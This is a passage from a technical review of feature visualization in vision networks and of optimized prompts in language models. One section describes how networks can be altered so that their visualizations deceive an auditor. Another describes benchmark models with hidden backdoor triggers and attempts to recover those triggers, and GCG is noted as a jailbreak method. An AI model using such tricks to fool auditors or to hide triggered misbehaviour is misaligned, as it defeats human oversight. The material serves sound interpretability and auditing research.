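Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's optimized image can have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained Inception-V1 network. Part of the circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from an activation-maximization search, which is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. The altered unit responds to photographs as before, for example to feathers, but during a search it behaves like a different unit, and the search produces a picture of a donut. The researchers could also make the search produce the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

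A second alteration does not need a detector. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component that has no effect at ordinary activations but dominates at higher ones. Optimizing an image for each of the 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

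Both alterations require access to the network and an intention to deceive, so they matter most to an auditor examining a model someone else trained. Looking at top-activating photographs would expose these tricks, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that others have found ways to manipulate those too.

For networks that nobody has tampered with, they propose a simple check. If an image optimized for the class "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate mostly the same units between input and output as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer in Inception-V1, using ten optimized images for each of ten classes. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical for photographs of different classes. Optimized images scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, which means that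 the activations for a "cat" image were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

The result doesn't arise merely because the optimized images are unusual inputs. The researchers tested this with photographs of objects that belong to none of the network's classes. In all but the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than an optimized image and a photograph of its class.

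Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this for output units in one network and for one visualization method. It concerns how the activation is produced more than the activation itself. A picture could correctly show something that excites a unit but excite it through other units that photographs rarely use. It would then be a poor guide to the circuit but could still help someone predict the unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

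### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

Even a perfect search on an honest network would return only the extremes of the unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues also proved how little can follow from these alone. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Each of the $d$ numbers in an input lies between 0 and 1, and so does the activation.
- A person receives the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activation, along with the two activation values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$.
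- The person knows what general type of function the unit computes, but not its weights or training data.
- The person may use any rule to predict the activation for all other inputs, and the score is the largest error on any of them.

Guessing halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ and every rule there is another unit $f'$ of the same type, with the same extremes, for which the rule's largest error is at least

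$$\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof is easiest to follow when the input is a single number. Suppose the activation is lowest at one input and highest at a larger one. One possible function stays at the minimum until the midpoint between these inputs, then rises to the maximum. Another reaches the maximum by the midpoint and stays there. The two functions have the same extremes but differ by the full range at the midpoint, so any single prediction of the activation there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

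Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What the person knows about the unit | Guaranteed prediction of the activation, even approximately? | Guaranteed to tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| Made of linear pieces, always rising, or convex | No | No |
| Cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
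| Linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| Linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

When inputs have a fixed length, the preferred input of a linear filter determines all its level sets, but the theorem limits each pixel separately. The best input then sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so it shows only the signs of the weights. For example, the functions $0.9x_1-0.1x_2+0.1$ and $0.1x_1-0.9x_2+0.9$ both reach their maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$, but at $(1,1)$ the first equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1.

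The theorem is a worst-case result that counts errors on every possible input, including noise that the network will never receive. It doesn't establish how often training produces units whose responses can't be predicted, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer other kinds of example. They note that it extends to a handful of top-activating photographs. The same reasoning covers any finite set of equally activating images, because two functions can agree on all of them and differ elsewhere.

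There is slight evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in Inception-V1, people predicted activations better when the search path turned less in its first steps (the rank correlation between accuracy and turning angle was −0.36). A second measure of the path's straightness was unrelated to accuracy.

### Tests with people

People know things that the theorem leaves out, such as what photographs usually look like, so their success has to be measured. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave participants nine images that strongly activated a unit in Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimized images and 92%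 when they were photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance.

A second experiment varied how many images participants saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. The extra images helped much more when they were photographs. One possible reason is that the differences among photographs show which variations still activate the unit, but the comparison also added weakly activating images, so it can't isolate this effect. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did not do significantly better on units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones.

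Photographs may have had an unfair advantage over optimized images, since the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is a good answer if the goal is to predict responses to photographs, but it doesn't address the claim that optimized images isolate what causes a unit to respond.

The same group, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, tested this claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which should be easy for someone who knows what activates the unit.

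Participants chose correctly 68% of the time with optimized images (67% in the paper's main results), 66% to 67% with photographs or other visualizations, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%. Even the two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only 69% with optimized images and 73% with photographs. Optimized images helped, but they had no advantage over photographs or other visualizations on the task that should have suited them best. The task was limited because the squares had a fixed size and could not isolate small features, and because the two copies activated the unit almost equally in some trials.

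Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a much larger experiment in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, using the task with two different photographs. Photographs were better examples than optimized images for every network, giving an accuracy of about 80%. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand.

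They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The examples still came from the top of the activation range, but the strongly activating test photograph now came from the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized images and also dropped sharply with photographs. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so people who had seen the strongest examples could not reliably recognize inputs that activated the unit only a little less. The activations formed one smooth distribution, which makes it less likely that the test photographs belonged to a separate group. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a description of the maximum may not extend to lower activations.

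A later control suggests that even the scores on easier tasks overstate what people learned from strongly activating images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced those images with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. This adds to the evidence that it helps to know what does not activate a unit, but it also means that 50% is too low a baseline for this type of task.

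Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. They tested sparse-autoencoder features from six recent networks. The median click score ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, although those features had the lowest click score. A set of examples can therefore seem clear without being informative. Participants always saw an optimized image together with nine photographs and heatmaps, so the scores don't show how much the optimized image contributed.

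None of these studies gave participants a set of images designed to show a unit's invariances. The experiments of 2020 and 2021 came closest, because their sets of nine optimized images were generated with the diversity term. But they did not compare varied sets with nearly identical ones, or tell participants that the differences between the images had little effect on the unit's response. The results are evidence that optimized images help people predict a unit's response to photographs less than other photographs do. The experiments did not test whether people would predict better if they knew a unit's invariances.

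### Newer alternatives to a single optimum

Since 2025, researchers have mainly tried to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (2025) presents a visualization method that did best in a study with 58 participants, whose tasks included saying in a few words what a picture showed. This suggests that the pictures are easier to read, but naming what a picture shows is easier than predicting a unit's response to new inputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the task with covered squares again, but for output units. Among 174 participants, the type of visualization significantly affected how often people were right, so the 2021 result may not hold for every method and layer.

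*LINE* (2026) uses a language model instead of gradients to search for concepts, generates an image of each, and keeps those that activate the unit most. The images often activate the unit less than gradient-optimized ones do, which the paper attributes to the gradient method exploiting meaningless artefacts. The search can miss a feature that is hard to put into words. It failed for one unit associated with graduation clothing, partly because it began from a list of unrelated labels.

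A more fundamental change is to replace the single optimum with a whole distribution of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for the distribution that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, the solution is

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)} ,$$

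where a larger $\beta$ favours stronger activations and $\beta=0$ gives back ordinary images. They sample from it with an image generator that the unit's activation steers. They argue that this also improves on lists of top-activating examples, because a strict cutoff tends to select images that barely pass it, and a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them.

If two images activate the unit equally, the factor $e^{\beta f(x)}$ is the same for both, so their relative probability depends only on how common each is among natural images. An ideal sample would therefore vary along each level set as natural images do. It would show common changes that the unit ignores, but rarely unusual ones.

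## Searches for equally activating images in vision networks

Researchers have to make images to find the unusual changes that a unit tolerates. They can apply changes they have thought of, such as rotation, or run a search that alters the image freely while keeping the unit's activation high.

### Testing chosen changes

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the changes in advance. They shifted and rotated striped patterns, and they filmed natural scenes at 60 frames per second while the view moved sideways, rolled, or circled an object. They computed their invariance score for each kind of change, with higher scores meaning more tolerance.

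In a three-layer network, the deeper layers tolerated shifts slightly less and both kinds of rotation more. Training 100 copies of the network at each depth confirmed a small overall gain. In another network, which pools neighbouring positions, the score for circling an object rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, and the score for shifts in the videos rose from 15.2 to 23.0.

Cadena and colleagues point out that a test of this kind cannot reveal an invariance that nobody thought of. One unit they studied responds to a circle in the lower half of its receptive field and tolerates changes in the circle's colour and size. Shifting or rotating the image moves the circle, so the unit would probably score as intolerant on both tests, and neither test involves colour. Natural video contains too many kinds of change to list, but it mixes them. Goodfellow and colleagues turned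 their camera by hand, which added other movements, and their video scores agreed less well with the scores from striped patterns for rotation than for shifts.

### A joint search for different images

Cadena and colleagues left it to the search to find the changes. It starts from several images of noise, usually six, and adjusts them all together to increase

$$\sum_{i} f(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i)+\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

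Here $f(x_i)$ is the unit's activation for image $x_i$, and $P(x_i)$ is the image's probability according to a network trained on small photographs. Including this probability discourages noise. The distance $d$ compares the activations that two images produce in the layer just before the unit, and the search tries to increase $d$ for the two most similar images. The researchers used the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. Ding and colleagues later used a similar rule for mouse neurons.

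In one 256-channel layer of VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, rewarding differences between images increased the distance between the two most similar ones at least twofold and up to 100-fold, while reducing activation by no more than 10%. Repeated searches from different noise images, a common way to look for variety, would therefore have missed most of the variation these units tolerate. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so training must have produced these invariances.

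Many units fell between two types. *Texture detectors* respond to a pattern wherever it lies in the receptive field. One responds to a dark grid with a particular line spacing, whatever the position and orientation of the lines. *Shape detectors*, such as the unit that responds to a circle, respond only when the pattern is in a particular place, but they still respond if it is slightly distorted.

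Cadena and colleagues then tested both interpretations on new images. If a unit detects texture, it should be possible to make a large sheet of texture whose every crop activates the unit. They optimized such sheets, twice as large as the receptive field, and for a fair number of units the crops activated the unit almost as strongly as the original images. For shape detectors, the activation dropped substantially.

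The test for shape detectors uses averages of images that activate the same unit. Suppose a unit detects a corner by combining two complex cells, one for the horizontal edge and one for the vertical. Averaging two striped patches usually gives another striped patch, unless their phases are opposite, so the average of two images that activate the corner unit should activate it too. Cadena and colleagues averaged all 15 pairs of a unit's six images. The averages strongly activated shape detectors but not texture detectors, whose patterns blurred when averaged. Units that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

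The classifier ResNet-50 has similar accuracy and was trained on the same photographs, but its early layers contained almost no texture detectors. Cadena and colleagues argue that ordinary activation maximization would not have shown this difference. They also searched a digital twin of monkey V1, found only simple and complex cells, and concluded that V1 neurons probably have no other major invariances. A digital twin can't support such a strong conclusion, and Bashiri and colleagues later found signs of a few more types of invariance in a different twin.

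### Contour maps of monkey neurons

Wang and Ponce mapped images across many response levels, which six images near the maximum can't show. They worked first in monkeys, recording from V1, V4 and the posterior part of the inferotemporal cortex. They made their images with a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a naturalistic picture. For each recording site, which could be one neuron or a small cluster, a search adjusted the numbers to raise the firing rate. They then laid out a hemisphere of images around the best one, using the three main directions in which the list had changed during the search. They showed the monkey a regular grid of these images, which gave a two-dimensional map of firing rates, and analysed 90 such maps.

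Each map has contours drawn at 21 levels. Every piece of a contour is either a closed loop or a line that runs off the edge, and the number of loops and lines at each level is the map's *topological signature*. A sharp, isolated peak has a single loop around it at many levels. Contours around a broad peak soon run off the edge as the level drops, and a rugged map has several contour pieces even at levels near the top.

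Wang and Ponce summarized each signature by the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop. This level fell from V1 to V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (the rank correlation with the area's place in this order was −0.57), so isolated peaks were more common in the later areas and rugged maps in V1. Units in an artificial network showed the same trend with depth (−0.59). Each map covers only two dimensions, which the researchers chose so that it would pass through a peak. A map with one peak therefore doesn't rule out others elsewhere.

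The neuron whose contour ran round the colour wheel was in the inferotemporal cortex. The search for its best image produced a round, reddish-pink object. Along the contour at 80% of the maximum, the object kept roughly the same shape while its colour went through the hues in order. The neuron also responded, though less strongly, to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, which supports the view that its response depends little on colour.

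A closed contour alone is weak evidence of a special invariance, because any two-dimensional map through a smooth peak contains one. Contours without a simple name appeared in all three areas and were more common than ones like the hue circle.

Wang and Ponce suggest that the changes along a contour usually have no name because a neuron responds to several features at once, and a loss in one can offset a gain in another. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of how round and how red an object is. Along a contour, the object becomes redder by exactly as much as it becomes less round. No ordinary word describes this exchange, even though both features have names. With dozens of features, most of them nameless, a contour would match an ordinary word only by coincidence.

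### Hundreds of thousands of searches in one network

In an artificial network, Wang and Ponce could search all 4,096 dimensions of the generator. They used a version of ResNet-50 with *adversarial training*, in which a network learns to classify correctly images that contain small changes designed to mislead it. Such networks are called robust. For an image $G(z)$ that the generator makes from the numbers $z$, the search minimizes

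$$|f(G(z))-c|+\beta\,D(G(z),I^*),$$

where $c$ is the chosen activation, $I^*$ is the image at a peak and $D$ is a measure of perceptual distance. A positive $\beta$ finds the nearest image with activation $c$, and a negative $\beta$ finds the farthest. The researchers studied 60 units in each of six layers, at 11 activation levels, with five kinds of search and 40 repetitions, which makes 792,000 searches.

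Some searches for the farthest image started at the peak and others at random. In every layer, the searches from random starting points ended farther from the peak, about 1.5 and 1.6 times as far in two middle layers and more than that in late layers. The starting point would make no difference if the level set were one connected piece and a search could reach every part of it. Wang and Ponce conclude that the units have several peaks, which are isolated in late layers and better connected by ridges in middle layers. This conclusion depends on the searches not getting stuck. It also applies only to images that the generator can make, and a ridge between two peaks could run through other images.

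For searches that started at the peak, the researchers compared the distances from the peak to the farthest and nearest images with the same activation. In middle layers the gap was large, so the image can change a lot in some directions with little effect on a unit's activation. In the last layer before the output, the farthest image was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest. In the quadratic approximation, the steepest direction therefore has about three times the curvature of the flattest, whereas for an ideal complex cell the ratio is infinite.

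The preferred input therefore describes some units better than others. For a late unit, a peak image and the rate at which activation falls around it describe the area near that peak fairly well, but give no information about the other peaks. For a middle-layer unit, they leave out the flat directions even close to the peak.

### Changing one layer while holding a unit steady

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze, which looks for the most extreme changes that a unit tolerates. It starts from a reference image $x^*$, such as the unit's preferred input, and has two objectives:

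$$\text{maximize } \|a_k(x)-a_k(x^*)\| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{minimize } |f(x)-f(x^*)| ,$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $k$, and layer 0 is the pixels themselves. Most searches combine such objectives into a weighted sum, and the result then depends on the weights. Stretch-and-Squeeze instead ranks the candidate images by whether any other candidate is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. It needs only the activations and no gradient, so it could in principle run on living neurons, although Tausani and colleagues haven't tried this yet.

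They tested it on 77 output units of a robust ResNet-50, each representing one category of object. When distance was measured in layer 0, the pixels, the images were on average 271 away from the preferred input, and the activation was 34% lower. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance is $\sqrt{150528}\approx 388$. A distance of 271 corresponds to a typical change of 0.70 in each value, while two photographs of the same category are about 143 apart. Reversing the two objectives produced images that silenced the units completely at a distance of 72. Pixel distance therefore predicts a unit's activation very poorly, as it did for the mouse neurons.

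A 34% drop is large for images that are supposed to be equally activating, and more than twice what Ding and colleagues allowed. Tausani and colleagues point out that most of their images still activated the unit more strongly than 99.9% of photographs do, because the preferred input activates it far more strongly than ordinary images do. The images show that the unit stays highly active after extreme changes, but they are not strictly samples from one level set.

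How the images differed from the preferred input depended on the layer in which the search measured distance. Measuring it in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Using a middle layer changed texture and colour, and using a late layer changed the object's pose or the number of objects. A simple classifier could tell from an image's pixels which of the three searches had produced it. Its accuracy was above 80% for the robust network and nearly 100% for a standard one, compared with 33% for guessing.

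### Why the layer matters

The level set is the same in all three cases, because a unit's activation doesn't depend on how distance is measured. But each search looks for the farthest points in the level set, and those depend on the measure. Brightening every value in an image by 0.5 moves it by 194 in pixel distance, while replacing an object that fills a tenth of the image, changing each value there by 0.5, moves it by 61. If neither change affects a unit's activation, a search that rewards pixel distance will favour brightening.

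Late layers of a classifier probably respond little to brightness, so changing brightness would barely help the late-layer search. That search has to find something that the late layer still represents but the output unit ignores, such as the pose of a cup. Consistent with this, images from the pixel search differed from the preferred input mostly in the network's early layers, while those from the late-layer search differed mostly in its last layers.

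The studies are also hard to compare because their results depend on the distance measure. Ding and colleagues measured distance in pixel space, Cadena and colleagues measured it in the layer just before the unit, and Wang and Ponce used a perceptual measure, so each search favoured different parts of the level sets.

A short list of images also can't cover the range of changes a unit tolerates. For one unit, which represents the chickadee, Tausani and colleagues made 500 images with each distance measure. They estimated that each set varied along 10 to 30 independent dimensions. Even with only two settings per dimension, 20 dimensions give about a million combinations. By contrast, the families of images that described V1 neurons in digital twins needed only one or two dimensions.

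### Whether people recognize the images

Tausani and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize images that activate an output unit about as strongly as a photograph of its category does. They showed 25 people 540 images for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of 12 categories after each image. Images from the robust network were easier to recognize than those from the standard network, whichever layer was used to measure distance. Recognition was best with pixel distance and worst with late-layer distance for the robust network, but best with late-layer distance for the standard network.

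People recognized the robust network's preferred inputs about as well as photographs, but the equally activating images showed that the network's categories match human ones less well for the changes that its deeper layers tolerate. The preferred inputs alone would have suggested that adversarial training had made the network's categories match human ones.

This pattern did not hold in every network. Tausani and colleagues tried a network trained against a different type of adversarial change, and its images stayed as recognizable or became more so with depth, although recognizability was measured with other robust networks instead of people. In vision transformers, a newer type of image network, pixel distance gave the least recognizable images, and the middle and late layers gave similar results. In the test with people, participants only named the object in each picture and did not predict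 a unit's activation for new images.

### Images that match a whole layer

A stricter kind of search requires every unit in a layer to have the same activation for two images. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls such images *model metamers*, after the term for lights of different composition that look identical to people. A search for metamers samples the preimage of the layer's activation vector. In a feedforward network, matching one layer also matches all later layers, including the output.

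The search starts from noise and takes 24,000 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|},$$

where $A$ is the list of activations for a photograph and $A'$ is the list for the new image. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if the match was much closer than for random pairs of images and the network gave the image the same label as the photograph. Participants then sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles.

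For ten standard networks, people recognized metamers from early layers well, but recognition fell with depth and was close to chance in the last layers. Most late-layer metamers looked like noise. Two networks trained to recognize spoken words gave the same result, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise. Neither training without labels nor training that made networks rely less on texture solved the problem.

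Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's resistance to adversarial changes and how well people recognized its metamers. A network can also have recognizable metamers without being a good model of vision. For example, the metamers of a network that copied its input unchanged would be perfectly recognizable.

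Tausani and colleagues compared metamers with their own images by classifying both with other robust networks, which had agreed well with human judgements. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

| Network that the images came from | Layer used in the search | Metamers recognized | Stretch-and-Squeeze images recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 99% | 22% |
| Standard | Middle | 88% | 26% |
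| Standard | Late | 12% | 64% |
| Robust | Pixels | 99% | 94% |
| Robust | Middle | 99% | 86% |
| Robust | Late | 99% | 89% |

For the standard network, the two methods give opposite trends. Tausani and colleagues attribute this to the methods' objectives, since metamers stay as close as possible to a photograph in the chosen layer, while Stretch-and-Squeeze moves as far from it as possible. A metamer that matches the photograph's pixels is the photograph itself, so it must be recognizable.

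Two other differences could contribute. Stretch-and-Squeeze uses the same image generator as Wang and Ponce, which rules out most noise, whereas the metamer search can change every pixel freely. The standard network's late-layer metamers also seem to match poorly in this comparison. Their average distance from the photograph in that layer was 357, compared with 385 between two photographs of the same category. In the robust network, these distances were 8 and 239. The 12% in the table is therefore weak evidence about true metamers, although Feather and colleagues, who excluded poor matches, also found late-layer metamers unrecognizable.

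### Does the unreadability come from the search or the network?

An equally activating image that looks like noise may reflect a property of the network, or the search may have picked an unhelpful example. Some early studies had found that images matched to a late layer were unreadable, while others had produced readable ones. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) examined this disagreement by running the same search with different regularizers. For a standard ResNet-50, the images looked like the starting noise when no regularizer was used, but showed some of the colour patterns of the photograph being matched when the regularizers favoured smooth images.

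A regularizer changes which image the search returns without changing the network. The preimage always contains the original photograph, which is readable, and may also contain images that look like noise. Calling a network's invariances readable or unreadable therefore makes little sense without saying how the images were chosen.

Nanda and colleagues also tried a regularizer that favors images that look different from the photograph. This produced images unlike the photograph for every network they tested, including robust ones, so such images exist for all these networks whichever regularizer is used. We don't know what share of the preimage they make up, because these searches don't sample it evenly. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method.

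The same search can still reveal differences between networks. Nanda and colleagues asked people whether an image found without a regularizer looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. People chose the photograph 5% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 99.5% for a robust one. Feather and colleagues found that a smoothness regularizer made a standard network's metamers easier to recognize, but less so than adversarial training did. The network must therefore cause at least part of the difficulty in recognizing these images.

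Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to other networks, which generally failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. The limits of human vision therefore don't fully explain why people can't recognize such images. Across 219 layers of various networks, people and other networks tended to succeed and fail on the same metamers. Many of the unrecognizable images thus reflect invariances specific to one network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these.

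People might have peculiar invariances too, which would weaken the case against the networks. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this because the search needs access to a system's internal activations. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this in *MAME* by measuring which changes people fail to notice. They used a robust ResNet-50 to choose directions of change, altered a photograph along them, and adjusted the size of the change according to each participant's answers. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers match human vision relatively poorly. Metamer tests can miss changes that people ignore but the network doesn't, because they start from what the network ignores.

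Whether unreadable images count against describing a unit by its invariances depends on which inputs the description has to cover. A description that only has to predict the unit's activation on photographs can leave out noise-like images if it states this restriction. But if it has to cover everything that could activate the unit, these images matter a great deal, because nobody who had seen only the preferred input would expect them. Showing a few of them doesn't solve the problem, since people can't generalize from one patch of noise to another.

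Lacking a name for the changes between readable images is less of an obstacle. Tausani and colleagues call their own labels, such as "pose" and "texture", approximate because the changes are too complex for a short phrase. But a description doesn't need a name if it includes a rule for making new images and the unit responds to those images as predicted. The sheets of texture that Cadena and colleagues optimized meet this standard, as does the two-part formula for mouse neurons. Wang and Ponce's unnamed contours don't yet meet it, because a contour only connects images for which the researchers had already measured or interpolated the unit's response. To turn a contour into a description, researchers would have to work out what its images have in common and use that to predict the unit's response to images from outside the map.

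## Optimized prompts and sampled preimages in language models

The searches in image networks depend on changing a picture slightly and seeing whether a unit's activation rises or falls. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and one token can't be changed gradually into another. Researchers who want to find a language feature's preferred input, or sample the inputs that produce the same activation, have therefore had to adapt the search or replace it.

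### Why text is hard to search

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a search can change those numbers gradually. But the result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024), Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar note that replacing it with the embedding of the nearest real token can remove most of the activation.

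The usual workaround uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. If $g$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing token $a$ with token $b$ there changes the activation by roughly

$$(E_b-E_a)\cdot g ,$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two embeddings. One backward pass through the model scores every possible replacement at every position. The formula is accurate only for small steps, and a replacement is a large one, so the search runs the model on a sample of high-scoring candidates and keeps the best. This method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), comes from research on prompts that make models comply with requests they were trained to refuse.

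The scores only roughly predict how much a replacement will raise the activation. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) sampled from the 1,024 best-scoring replacements and found that those near the top of the list raised the activation barely more often than those near the bottom, though the few very large improvements came disproportionately from the top.

The other difficulty is that almost all token sequences are gibberish, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2\times10^{56}$ sequences of 12 tokens. A search that rewards only activation tends to produce a mix of word fragments, stray punctuation and several scripts, much as the same kind of search in an image network produces noise. Sampling sequences at random to find equally activating inputs would fail for the same reason.

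### Prompts that activate a unit most

Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt $t$ that maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\lambda H(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation and $H(t)$ is the average cross-entropy per token, which measures how surprising a language model finds the text. The best value of $\lambda$ differs from unit to unit, so EPO uses eight values at once and keeps one prompt for each. In every round it makes 32 copies of each prompt, replaces one token in each copy with a high-scoring candidate, and picks the best of the 256 copies for each $\lambda$. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, because the search often gets stuck. After 300 rounds the user has a range of prompts, from readable ones with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation.

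One experiment searched for 12-token prompts that strongly activate neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model. One neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The prompt search found that combinations like "i.e. for example" activate it even more strongly, and that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Searching a dataset did not turn up the combinations, and finding the misspelling that way would have required a very large dataset. The neuron tolerates translation and misspelling, so the prompts revealed something about its invariances, even though the search optimized only for high activation.

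The same neuron's activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5, so the prompts near the maximum do not describe its lower range. The search results also depended heavily on the random starting prompt. Over 60 searches, the highest activation each search found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single search could have missed the neuron's main pattern.

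*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests such methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a sparse-autoencoder feature with readable text, defined as text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The paper also introduces two variants of EPO that make larger changes to the prompt. One periodically uses GPT-4o to propose new prompts based on the current ones. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and uses a second language model to fill in the rest.

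Ordinary EPO produced a higher activation than the top dataset examples for 95.1% of the features. In 97.3% of cases, it also beat prompts that GPT-4o wrote using the dataset examples and an automatic description of the feature. The variant that fills in text beat ordinary EPO for 60% of the features.

The optimized prompts corrected misleading accounts of two features. The top dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but optimized prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more strongly, so it isn't selective for recent fame. An automatic description of the other feature misled GPT-4o, and the optimized prompts showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". Graham and colleagues present these as individual cases and don't report how often an optimized prompt corrected a description.

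The methods did much worse when the goal was to recover a hidden trigger. The benchmark includes ten models trained to misbehave when a certain phrase or situation appears in the prompt, and the search could reward prompts only for causing the misbehaviour, not for activating a known feature. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a password of two or three tokens. Replacing one token at a time gives no sign of progress if the model reacts only to the complete phrase. When the researchers gave the search a direction inside the model that they had trained to detect one of the triggers, the resulting prompts caused the misbehaviour nearly 100% of the time. Training this direction requires examples of the trigger, which an auditor would not normally have.

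ADAPT, a method from Cardoso and colleagues, first builds prompts by adding likely next tokens, and sometimes inserting tokens in the middle, while keeping the sequences that activate the feature most. It then improves these prompts by replacing tokens, choosing some replacements using gradients and others for their high probability under the language model. It divides the prompts into three groups and selects within each group separately, so near-copies of one early success can't fill the whole population.

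On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the features, EPO for 78.6%, and BEAST, which only adds tokens at the end, for 84.0%. These comparisons don't account for readability, which strongly affects how the older methods rank. GCG beat EPO for 63.2% of the features here, but in ContextBench, which counted only readable prompts, EPO beat GCG for 92.4%. Cardoso and colleagues also let GCG work on six independent prompts at once, which gave GCG an advantage.

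Readable prompts may not be needed. Adding a penalty for unnatural text to GCG lowered the activations it reached and did not help three raters recognize the feature's pattern in the prompts for 60 features. Prompts with higher activation were easier to interpret even when they were gibberish, with a correlation of 0.65 for plain GCG. But the raters had already seen a description of the feature and its top dataset examples, and a prompt got full marks only if it matched those examples. A prompt in another language could get at most four points out of five. The ratings therefore measure whether optimized prompts agree with dataset examples, and a prompt that revealed an invariance missing from the examples would have lost points.

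Unlike the image searches of Cadena and colleagues, none of these methods rewards prompts for differing from one another while keeping the feature's activation above a set level. These methods show what activates a feature most strongly, and someone has to compare the prompts to find any invariances.

### Sampling the inputs behind an activation

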